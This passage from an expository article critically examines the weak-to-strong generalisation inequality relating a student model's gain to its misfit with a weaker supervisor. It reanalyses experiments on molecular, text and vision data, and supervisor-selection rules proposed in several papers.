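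3. They estimated the weak error, the student error and the misfit on another 2,000 fresh inputs.

Charikar and colleagues ran this procedure in three variants. In the realizable variant, the student has the target's representation, and only the supervisor's comes from pretraining. In the pretrained variant, both representations come from pretraining. In the perturbed variant, both are copies of the target's network with random noise added to every weight. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the supervisor. In all three, they found that the gain was "more or less exactly" the misfit.

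Algebra alone predicts this result for the realizable variant. The target is in V and the head has no limit on its weights, so the gain of the best fit equals its misfit for any supervisor. Only a finite sample or incomplete training could move the points off the diagonal, and the sample was large for such a small head. Fitting 16 weights to 2,000 labels raises the misfit by roughly 16/2,000, or 0.8 per cent, and lowers the gain by about as much. Estimating the quantities on 2,000 fresh inputs adds noise of a few per cent if the student's error is no larger than the misfit. The realizable plot therefore shows that gradient descent came close to the best fit, but it could hardly have contradicted the theorem.

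The other two variants are a stronger test because the target is generally outside V. In the pretrained variant, ten tasks can constrain at most ten of the 16 directions in feature space, so the student's features might not be able to express every new target, but the gain still matched the misfit.

A rough calculation for the perturbed variant suggests why. With linear heads, the gain is the supervisor's error outside V minus the approximation error ε. Call the supervisor's error outside V A. If that error is uncorrelated with the part of the target that the student cannot express, the misfit is A + ε, and

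G = A − ε = M − 2ε.

The supervisor's noise has five times the standard deviation of the student's. If small changes to the weights have proportional effects on the features, A is about 25 times ε, so the gain is about 92 per cent (24/26) of the misfit. The 8 per cent shortfall is easy to miss on a scatter plot. The result therefore depends on the noise levels that Charikar and colleagues chose, which made the supervisor much worse than the student. With equal noise levels, the same calculation gives a gain of zero and a misfit of 2ε.

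Points also fall near the diagonal whenever the student is far more accurate than its supervisor, as with early stopping. If the student's error is 1 per cent of the supervisor's, the triangle inequality limits the misfit to between 81 and 121 per cent of the supervisor's error, while the gain is 99 per cent of it. If the student's error is a quarter of the supervisor's, the misfit can be anywhere from 25 to 225 per cent. The hardest tests of the theorem are tasks where the student is only slightly better than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues report the simulations only as plots of gain against misfit, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 100 tasks were of this kind.

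### Molecular properties

The molecular experiments test how well models predict physical properties of molecules, such as solubility, on three public datasets: ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop. The student is MolBERT, a transformer language model with 12 layers and 768 features, which its developers pretrained for 100 epochs on GuacaMol, a collection of molecules. The supervisors are smaller transformers, with two layers and between 8 and 96 features, which Charikar and colleagues pretrained on the same collection for only two epochs. All the models then learned only a linear head for each task. Each dataset has three different splits into training, validation and test molecules, and the whole procedure ran once on each split.

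Charikar and colleagues conclude from the plots that the misfit accurately characterises the gain on all three datasets. They also publish tables for a different purpose, which is to choose among students trained by different supervisors. For each supervisor, these tables give the weak error minus the misfit and the student's true error, both averaged over the three divisions. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the amount by which the gain falls short of the misfit:

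E_s − (E_w − M) = M − G.

The next table applies this subtraction to the published averages. The results do not appear in the paper.

| Features in the supervisor | Lipop: M − G | ESOL: M − G | FreeSolv: M − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 3.16 | 3.69 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 3.43 | 6.53 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 1.62 | 2.51 |
| 24 | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 5.16 |
| 48 | 0.16 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 0.08 | 1.77 | 0.93 |
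| 96 | 0.17 | 2.28 | 3.69 |

The gain is below the misfit for all 24 combinations of supervisor and dataset. The shortfall, the difference between the two, varies by dataset as a share of the student's error. On Lipop, where the students' errors lie between 1.07 and 1.24, it is 3 to 16 per cent. On ESOL it is 70 to 164 per cent, and on FreeSolv it ranges from 1 per cent to just over 100 per cent.

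The tables do not give the misfit or the weak error separately, so they do not show what share of the misfit the students gained, or even whether a particular student beat its supervisor. Because the misfit is the gain plus the shortfall, the gain is at least half the misfit only if it is at least as large as the shortfall. For the 96-feature supervisor on ESOL, this requires a weak error of at least 3.67, the sum of the student's error (1.39) and the shortfall (2.28). That is more than two and a half times the student's error. For the supervisor of the same size on Lipop, the weak error needs to be only 1.25, compared with a student error of 1.07.

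The plots show that students with a larger misfit tend to gain more when the supervisors vary widely in quality. Some of that trend is automatic, because a bad supervisor is far from both the target and the student, which raises both the gain and the misfit. The tables show that the average gain on these datasets was always lower than the theorem requires for a target in V. The two results are compatible because a shortfall of similar size for every supervisor moves all the points down together and leaves the upward trend intact. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the error terms matter where the weak error minus the misfit is negative. The subtraction shows that the error terms matter for every supervisor they tested, including those for which the difference is positive.

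On Lipop, the shortfall tends to grow with the supervisor's size, from about 0.04 for the two smallest to 0.17 for the largest. This would be expected if larger supervisors learn more of the part of the target that a linear head on MolBERT's features cannot express, although a student's sampling error could also contribute. The other two datasets have no clear pattern, and the FreeSolv results are very noisy. The smallest FreeSolv shortfall, 0.09, comes from a row in which the weak error minus the misfit has a standard deviation of 4.9 across the three divisions. The consistent sign of the shortfall is therefore better evidence than any single value, but the rows are not independent, because all the supervisors for a dataset share the same student representation and the same divisions of the data.

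The size of the shortfall also depends on which molecules were used to measure the misfit. In the simulations, Charikar and colleagues measured it on a fresh sample. For the molecules, they say they ran the same procedure, but they do not say which part of the data they used to measure the misfit. If they used the test molecules, the calculation above is correct. If they used the student's training molecules, the published misfit is the student's training loss, which is normally lower than the misfit on new molecules. The true shortfall would then be larger than in the table, assuming the two errors were measured on test molecules.

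### Essays and reviews

Charikar and colleagues also ran the procedure on two collections of text. The first consists of essays by school pupils learning English, which graders had scored from 1 to 5 on cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. Predicting each score was a separate regression task. Only the training portion of the public data had labels, so Charikar and colleagues split that portion at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. The student was a standard BERT model with 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were smaller BERT models with two to eight layers and 128 to 768 features. The largest supervisor had as many features as the student and two thirds as many layers, so some student-supervisor pairs were much closer in size than any in the molecular experiments.

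The second collection consists of French reviews of public services, and the task was to predict a score from 0 to 4. The student was CamemBERT-large, a French language model with 335 million parameters and the largest student in the paper. Its eight supervisors were five smaller CamemBERT models and three models from another French family, FlauBERT. Models from a different family have their own pretraining and are more likely to have learned something that the student's features do not contain, so the FlauBERT pairs are a useful check on the theorem outside the realizable case.

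The plots for the text experiments largely follow the same trend as the others. Charikar and colleagues publish no tables for them, however, so readers cannot repeat the subtraction that revealed the shortfall in the molecular experiments. The results support the claim that gain rises with misfit across supervisors, but they are too coarse to establish that gain is at least the misfit.

### Reversing the roles

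When Charikar and colleagues swapped the student and supervisor in the pretrained and perturbed variants, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The rough formula from the perturbed variant gives the same result. Swapping the noise levels makes ε about 25 times A, so the misfit is still 26 units, but the gain is −24 units instead of 24. The student's loss is therefore 92 per cent of the misfit, as its gain was before the swap.

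The run with scarce pretraining data had the same outcome, although the role reversal was unintentional. Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 inputs each to five tasks with 250 each, which left the two-layer supervisor with better features than the eight-layer student. They kept 2,000 inputs for each later stage.

This run is the best experimental evidence that a large misfit can mean a large loss. The student was deeper than its supervisor and learned from as many weak labels as before, and only the pretraining differed. An experimenter who assumed the deeper network was stronger would have mistaken the misfit for an improvement. The experimenters could detect this mistake because they knew the target, but a real developer would need correct labels to find it.

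### Classification with GPT-2 and vision models

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the classification version of the inequality. They measured the gain as the reduction in cross-entropy on the test data, and the misfit as the KL divergence between the student's and the supervisor's predicted probabilities. The student's head is a weighted average of k ordinary classifier heads, usually with k = 100.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Ordinary training puts the supervisor's label first, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju put the student's prediction first because their theorem requires it. Their experiments therefore tested an unusual training method and do not directly show how misfit relates to gain in ordinary fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues prove a related inequality, with an error term, for misfit in the ordinary order, but it bounds the model's error with the prediction first and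 the truth second, which is not the usual test loss.

Their simulations followed the 2024 design, with a target network of random weights, a two-layer supervisor, an eight-layer student and 100 new tasks. The tasks had 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes instead of a numerical answer. The gain roughly equalled the misfit in each case, but the points were more scattered at 100 classes. The wider scatter is consistent with their theorem, whose error term is of the order √(c/k) for c classes. Ignoring constants, with k = 100, that is 0.14 for two classes and 1 for 100 classes.

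Mulgund and Pabbaraju ran the language experiments on four question-answering and sentiment datasets (BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity). The smallest GPT-2 model supervised GPT-2 medium, large and XL. The supervisor's head learned from correct labels on half the training data and labelled the other half for the students. They trained each student ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Every student had a lower average test loss than the supervisor, and on all four datasets the misfit rose and the loss fell from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 XL. On three of the datasets, accuracy never decreased with student size.

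AlexNet supervised two larger vision models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The model with the larger misfit again had lower test loss and higher accuracy. On ImageNet, one of these students exceeded the 64.2 per cent accuracy that Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair of models with ordinary training.

This pattern is the opposite of the one for nested student classes, in which a larger student's misfit is never greater than a smaller one's. It supports the reply that a larger pretrained network has different features, not just the smaller network's features plus more. But the larger students may also have stopped farther from their best fit, because the training objective is not convex in the weights of the heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju did not separate these two contributions to the misfit.

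They also tested k at 1, 10, 50 and 100 with the largest students. On every dataset except ImageNet, the difference between misfit and gain shrank as k grew, then leveled off. They suspect that ImageNet was an exception because it has 1,000 classes, far more than the number of heads. The convex combination brought the result closer to the theorem, but the misfit remained larger than the gain on the real datasets.

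The gain followed the misfit much more closely when Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels. But a gain measured this way is no longer the improvement on the task, and the difference can be large, as an earlier squared-loss example shows. With a target of 2e1 + e2 + e3 and a supervisor of 1.5e1 + e2 + e3, the student is 1.5e1 + e2. Measured against the target, the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student's is 1.25, so the student is worse by 1. Measured against 2e1 + e2, the best function in the student's class, the supervisor's error is 1.25 and the student's is 0.25, so the student appears better by 1. The misfit is 1 in both cases. The gain can therefore match the misfit closely after the replacement even when the student is worse than its supervisor at the real task.

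### Larger models with squared loss

Charikar and colleagues wrote that larger experiments on regression datasets used to train modern AI models would be a useful next step. Later researchers have run squared-loss experiments on weak-to-strong training, some with much larger models, but have mostly related the student's performance to something other than the misfit.

Xue and colleagues again tested molecular prediction with MolBERT as the student, but increased the number of supervisors to 150, all small transformers. They also ran two experiments with language models. In the first, 22 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, supervised a stronger embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, and the researchers trained only the task heads. In the second, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B, and the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. They measured classification error on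 the language tasks.

Xue and colleagues compared the student's error with a quantity computed from the two models' representations. It measures how much the student's most reliable features can express that the supervisor's cannot. In their theory, the errors that the student copies from the supervisor lie in this region, and they largely determine how far the student falls short of the same model trained on correct labels. The misfit reflects the errors that the student does not copy, so the two quantities describe different parts of the supervisor's error. Both can be computed without correct labels. Xue and colleagues report that their measure correlates strongly with the student's performance, including when they fine-tuned whole language models. This correlation does not test whether the gain is at least the misfit.

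*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) describes a squared-loss experiment in which models estimate a person's age from a photograph. The dataset, UTKFace, has 23,708 faces aged 0 to 116. The student was a version of CLIP, a vision model pretrained on images with captions, and the supervisors were five ResNet image models of increasing depth. The student tended to perform better, relative to its supervisor and to its own ceiling, when the two models' features overlapped less. This fits Theorem 1's account of linear heads, in which the student drops whatever part of the supervisor's error its own features cannot express. But feature overlap is only indirectly related to misfit, because a supervisor can have many features that the student lacks and put little weight on them.

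No published test appears to compare gain with misfit under squared loss for a student larger than the CamemBERT model of 2024. Xu and colleagues, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju, used classification losses in their language-model experiments. Readers could easily check a squared-loss test at that scale if the paper listed the weak error, the student error and the misfit separately, all from the same held-out inputs, along with the error of the student's head after training on correct labels.

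## Choosing among candidates by misfit

Theorem 1 also gives an upper bound on the student's error, E_s ≤ E_w − M, which Charikar and colleagues use to choose among students. A developer with several weak supervisors trains one student on each supervisor's labels, calculates E_w − M for each pair, and deploys the student with the smallest value. If the heads are linear with unconstrained weights and the target is in V, E_w − M equals the student's error, so this rule always picks the best student.

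The weak error alone would be a poor guide for choosing among candidates. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate by flipping correct labels. In one set they flipped the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, and in another they flipped the examples it got right with the most confidence. Students trained on these sets performed very differently. With errors from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then learned the errors, while with random errors they often kept improving. Subtracting the misfit from the weak error is an attempt to account for such differences, but the rule is for squared loss and these were classification tasks.

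### Eight supervisors on three datasets

Charikar and colleagues tried the rule on the eight supervisors in their molecular experiments. The first three rows below come from their tables, and the others are calculated from the same numbers. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the selected supervisor | 96 | 96 | 32 |
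| Error of the selected student | 1.0713 | 1.3914 | 4.9967 |
| Lowest error among the eight students | 1.0713 | 1.3914 | 3.8404 |
| Average error of the eight students | 1.15 | 2.05 | 6.51 |
| Rank correlation between E_w − M and student error | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Rank correlation between supervisor size and student accuracy | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The rule selected the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it selected the fourth best, whose error was 30 per cent above the lowest. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge the miss and point to the general trend, which is real, since the selected student still did better than the average of the eight.

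The last row makes the result less impressive. These supervisors had the same depth and the same short pretraining, and differed mainly in size. Always taking the largest one, which requires neither labels nor misfit, would have led to the same choice on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, where its student's error was 4.78. Over the whole list, ranking the students by supervisor size was more accurate than ranking them by the rule on two of the three datasets.

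These correlations are all rough, because each rests on eight averages over three splits of the data. On FreeSolv, the selected supervisor's value of E_w − M was −0.16 with a standard deviation of 1.03, and the best student's was 2.91 with a standard deviation of 2.81. On ESOL, the two best students differ by 0.07, less than the standard deviation of either. Some of this spread may be common to all the supervisors, since some splits are harder than others, but the tables don't include the paired differences needed to separate it out.

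ESOL also shows how the rule goes wrong. The supervisor with 24 features came last in the rule's ordering, but its student was the fourth best. The supervisor with 12 features came fifth, and its student was the worst of all, with an error of 3.44. The reason is the shortfall of the gain below the misfit, which was 1.14 for the first of these supervisors and 3.43 for the second. Since

E_w − M = E_s − (M − G),

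the rule orders students by their error minus their shortfall. A shortfall that is the same for every supervisor does no harm, but one that varies moves the students with the largest shortfalls up the list.

With linear heads, the shortfall is large when the supervisor captures a part of the target that the student cannot express. Suppose V consists of the linear combinations of e1 and e2, and the target is 2e1 + e2 + e3. One supervisor is 1.5e1 + e2. The student copies it, so the misfit is 0, and both E_w − M and the student's error are 1.25. The other supervisor is e1 + e2 + e3, with an error of 1. Its student is e1 + e2, so the misfit is 1 and E_w − M is 0. The rule selects this second student, whose error is 2. Including e3 lowers the supervisor's error, but not the student's, because the student cannot express e3.

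### Comparing supervisors takes labels

A developer needs correct labels for some inputs to calculate E_w, and could use the same labels to measure each student's error directly. Direct measurement requires no assumption about V. It is also usually more precise, because smaller errors vary less and a useful student makes smaller errors than its supervisor.

The rule would still help someone who knows the supervisors' errors but doesn't have the labels. For example, an organisation may have tested its human raters and kept only the scores, or the owner of a private test set may publish the supervisors' scores but not the answers. The developer could then train new students and compare them by measuring misfit on unlabelled inputs, provided the supervisors were scored on the same kind of input. Random noise in the test labels cancels out, because it adds the same amount to every supervisor's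 measured error and only differences between the scores matter.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the misfit cannot replace the scores altogether when the student is a linear function of its training labels. Its example, in the notation used here, has two supervisors, 2e1 + e2 + e3 and −2e1 + e2 − e3, and a student with the features e1 and e2. The misfit is 1 for both supervisors. The target is either 0.5e1 + e3 or its negative. In the first case, the first supervisor's student has an error of 4.25 and the second's has an error of 8.25. In the second case, the two errors are swapped. The supervisors' outputs, the students' outputs and the misfits are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

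The problem remains even when the target is realizable. If we drop e3 from the example's target, the target is in V and the gain is 1 for both supervisors, as Theorem 1 requires. But one student has an error of 3.25 and the other 7.25, and the sign of the target still determines which student has the lower error.

The amount of missing information is small, however. Write s₁ and s₂ for two students and E₁ and E₂ for their errors. Then

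E₁ − E₂ = E[s₁²] − E[s₂²] − 2E[t(s₁ − s₂)].

Unlabelled inputs give the first two averages, so labels are needed only for the last one. With m students, at most m − 1 such averages must be estimated, however many features each student has. Li and Cai prove that n labels are enough to find a weighted combination of the students whose error is, on average, at most v²(m − 1)/n above that of the best combination, where v² is an upper bound on the mean squared label at any input. With eight students and 700 labels, the excess is at most 1 per cent of v².

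One could instead train the student on those labels alone. Li and Cai compare the two approaches for normally distributed features. Combining weakly supervised students is better when the best combination captures most of the target and labels are few relative to the target's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of feature directions that the labels can usefully estimate. Suppose there are m supervisors, the label noise has variance σ², the effective dimension is D, and the best combination leaves an error of R that the student could in principle remove. The advantage then ends at around σ²(D − m + 1)/R labels. For eight supervisors with σ² = 1, D = 500 and R = 0.5, that is just under 1,000 labels.

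### One supervisor and several students

Charikar and colleagues propose the rule for choosing among supervisors. The same inequality also suggests a way to choose among strong models trained by one supervisor. The weak error E_w is then constant, so the student with the largest misfit M has the smallest E_w − M, and a developer can identify that student without any correct labels. This use is more attractive, but it depends entirely on the target being in every candidate's class.

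The running example shows what happens otherwise. The target is 2e1 + e2 and the supervisor is 1.5e1 + e2 + e3, so the weak error is 1.25. Four students all have unrestricted linear heads but use different sets of features.

| Student's features | Student | Misfit | E_w − M | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e2 and e3 | 1.5e1 + e2 + e3 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| e1 and e2 | 1.5e1 + e2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
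| e1 | 1.5e1 | 2 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| None | 0 | 4.25 | −3 | 5 |

Between the two middle rows, the rule selects the student that has only e1, although its error is five times as high as the other's. Among all four candidates, it selects the model that answers zero to everything. A developer who knew the weak error could take the negative values of E_w − M as a warning, but measuring that error requires true labels.

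Among nested classes, the candidate with the fewest features has the largest misfit, but whether removing a feature helps depends on the target. In the example, each feature contributes separately to the error. If the supervisor gives a feature weight a and the correct weight is b, the feature's contribution is (a − b)² for a student that has it and b² for a student that does not. Dropping the feature therefore helps only if a is more than twice b or has the wrong sign. Dropping e3 helps, because a is 1 and b is 0, but dropping e2 does not, because both are 1. The misfit rises by a² in either case, whatever b is.

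Incomplete training also raises the misfit, so the rule favours badly trained students too.

Some evidence supports choosing by misfit. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's GPT-2 experiments, the student with the largest misfit had the lowest test loss on each of the four datasets, but it was also the largest model.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that the rule should be applied only to students already known to have good representations for the task, not to a model without features. That excludes the last two rows of the table, and the rule then correctly ranks the student with e1 and e2 above the one that also has e3.

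How good do the representations have to be? For unrestricted linear heads, the gain differs from the misfit by at most 2√(M · ε), in either direction. Suppose that the approximation error of two students is at most ε and that their misfits are M₁ and M₂, with M₁ the larger. The first student is certain to be better if M₁ − 2√(M₁ · ε) exceeds M₂ + 2√(M₂ · ε), which simplifies to

√M₁ − √M₂ > 2√ε.

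If the misfits are 2 and 1, ε must be below 0.043. If they are 1.2 and 1, it must be below 0.0023. These are worst-case limits, so the student with the larger misfit may still be the better one when ε is bigger. But good features in the everyday sense, such as a strong record on other tasks, would not show that ε is this small, and checking it on the task itself requires correct labels.

### A measure computed from the representations

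Xue and colleagues propose a different measure for predicting which supervisor will produce the best student. It requires only the two pretrained models and a set of n inputs, and no labels, not even the supervisor's. A developer can calculate it before any fine-tuning.

1. Both models process the inputs, and the developer collects their features. For a model whose every layer will change in fine-tuning, Xue and colleagues use the activations inside the pretrained network instead.
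2. For each model, the developer keeps only the directions in which the features vary most, for example those with at least a tenth of the variance of the largest.
3. From the remaining features the developer builds an n-by-n matrix K, which holds the inner product of the features for each pair of inputs, divided by n. The matrix P = K(K + βI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and β is a small positive number, then acts as an approximate filter. Applied to a list of n labels, it keeps the patterns that a linear head on those features could produce and shrinks the rest.
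4. With P_s for the student and P_w for the supervisor, the measure is the norm of P_s(I − P_w), the most that this combined filter can stretch any list of labels.

The measure is close to 0 if the supervisor can express every pattern that the student can, and close to 1 if the student can express some pattern that the supervisor misses entirely. Under assumptions about the features, Xue and colleagues prove a limit on the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on correct labels. The difference is at most the square of the measure times the average squared label, plus a term that vanishes for large samples. The average squared label is the same for every supervisor on a dataset, so a smaller measure gives a tighter limit.

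For choosing among supervisors, this measure has an advantage over misfit, which covers only the part of a supervisor's labels that the student doesn't reproduce. With one fixed student, the approximation error ε is the same for every supervisor, so the students' errors differ only in how far each ends up from the best function in V. The measure bounds that distance, so it can rank supervisors even if the target is outside V.

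However, the measure depends on the worst possible labels rather than the task's actual labels. Suppose a student has features e1 and e2 and the target is 2e1. A supervisor whose only feature is e1 learns the target perfectly, and one whose only feature is e2 learns nothing, so students trained on their labels have errors of 0 and 4. With exact filters, the norm is 1 in both cases because each supervisor lacks one of the student's directions. The measure also doesn't account for how well the supervisor's fine-tuning went.

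In the experiments the measure predicted the student's error better than the supervisor's size did. Some supervisors with 64 features produced better students on the molecular data than some with 128, probably because the smaller ones had more pretraining, and the measure captured this. Among language models whose activation lists had at most 8,000 entries, the length of the list was a poor predictor of the student's error, while the measure still tracked it. The rule of taking the largest supervisor worked well on the eight supervisors above, but it therefore does not carry over to supervisors with more varied pretraining. Xue and colleagues compared their measure with size and with the number of directions kept, but not with misfit.

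In practice, the method still partly depends on labels. It has two settings for each model, the variance threshold and β. Xue and colleagues set all of them to 0.1 for the molecular data, but for the language models they fully fine-tuned, they tuned the settings on each dataset and reported the best result. Choosing the best setting requires the students' true errors, which a developer without labels would not have. A bad choice lowered the correlation moderately, but it stayed at around 0.6 or higher for every setting they tried on those models.

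All three sets of experiments fixed the student and varied the supervisor. For comparing several students of one supervisor, the measure has the same weakness as misfit. Removing features from the student can lower the norm of P_s(I − P_w) but never raise it, at least for exact projections. A student with no features would score 0, the best possible, because it would output zero for every input whether it was trained on weak or correct labels. The measure therefore has to be combined with each student's error when trained on correct labels, so correct labels are again needed.

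### Seeking disagreement and combining supervisors

Charikar and colleagues suggested seeking weak models with high misfit and training one student on several weak models, but they tested neither suggestion.

Choosing the supervisor with the highest misfit makes sense only when the supervisors are equally accurate. Let the target be 2e1 + e2 again, with a student that has e1 and e2. The supervisor 1.9e1 + e2 + 0.5e3 has a misfit of 0.25, and its student's error is 0.01. The supervisor e1 + e2 + 3e3 has a misfit of 9, and its student's error is 1. The second student improved far more because its supervisor was so bad, but its error is still 100 times larger than the first student's. Ranking the supervisors by E_w − M gives the right order here because it accounts for each supervisor's own error.

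A developer should look for a supervisor whose errors lie outside the student's class, however large those errors are. Li and Cai show that the usual ways of combining forecasts can miss such supervisors, because they minimise the error of the combined labels rather than that of the student trained on them. Suppose supervisor A is off by 0.1e1 + 3e3 and supervisor B is off by e1, where e1 lies in the student's class and e3 lies outside it. The weighted average with the lowest error gives A only 9 per cent of the weight, because A's error is nine times as large. A student trained on that average has an error of 0.84, while a student trained on A alone has an error of 0.01. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between two such errors has no upper limit. In a simulated set of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was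 0.34, against 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. All their experiments are synthetic, and they leave open how often real supervisors behave like this.

Averaging the supervisors' labels does not add up their misfits. The gain cannot exceed the largest gain from any single supervisor, because the averaged labels' squared error outside V never exceeds the largest of the individual supervisors' squared errors outside V. Li and Cai conclude that maximising the gain is the wrong objective.

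Combining supervisors can still help by lowering the student's error. For the same target and student, let the supervisors be 3e1 + e2 + e3 and e1 + e2 − e3. Each has an error of 2 and a misfit of 1, and the student trained on it has an error of 1. Their average equals the target, so the student trained on the average has no error. The misfit and gain are also 0 because there was nothing to correct, so a developer looking for large misfits would have discarded the average.

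Adding a supervisor lowers the error of the best weighted average only if the new supervisor's error inside V differs enough from the current average's error there. Two supervisors that disagree widely may therefore be redundant for the student if they make the same mistake on the features it can use. Xu and colleagues found lower test loss with averaged supervisors, which fits this account, but they did not measure which errors cancelled. According to Li and Cai, published methods for combining weak models mostly rely on weights that researchers set by hand or by rules of thumb.
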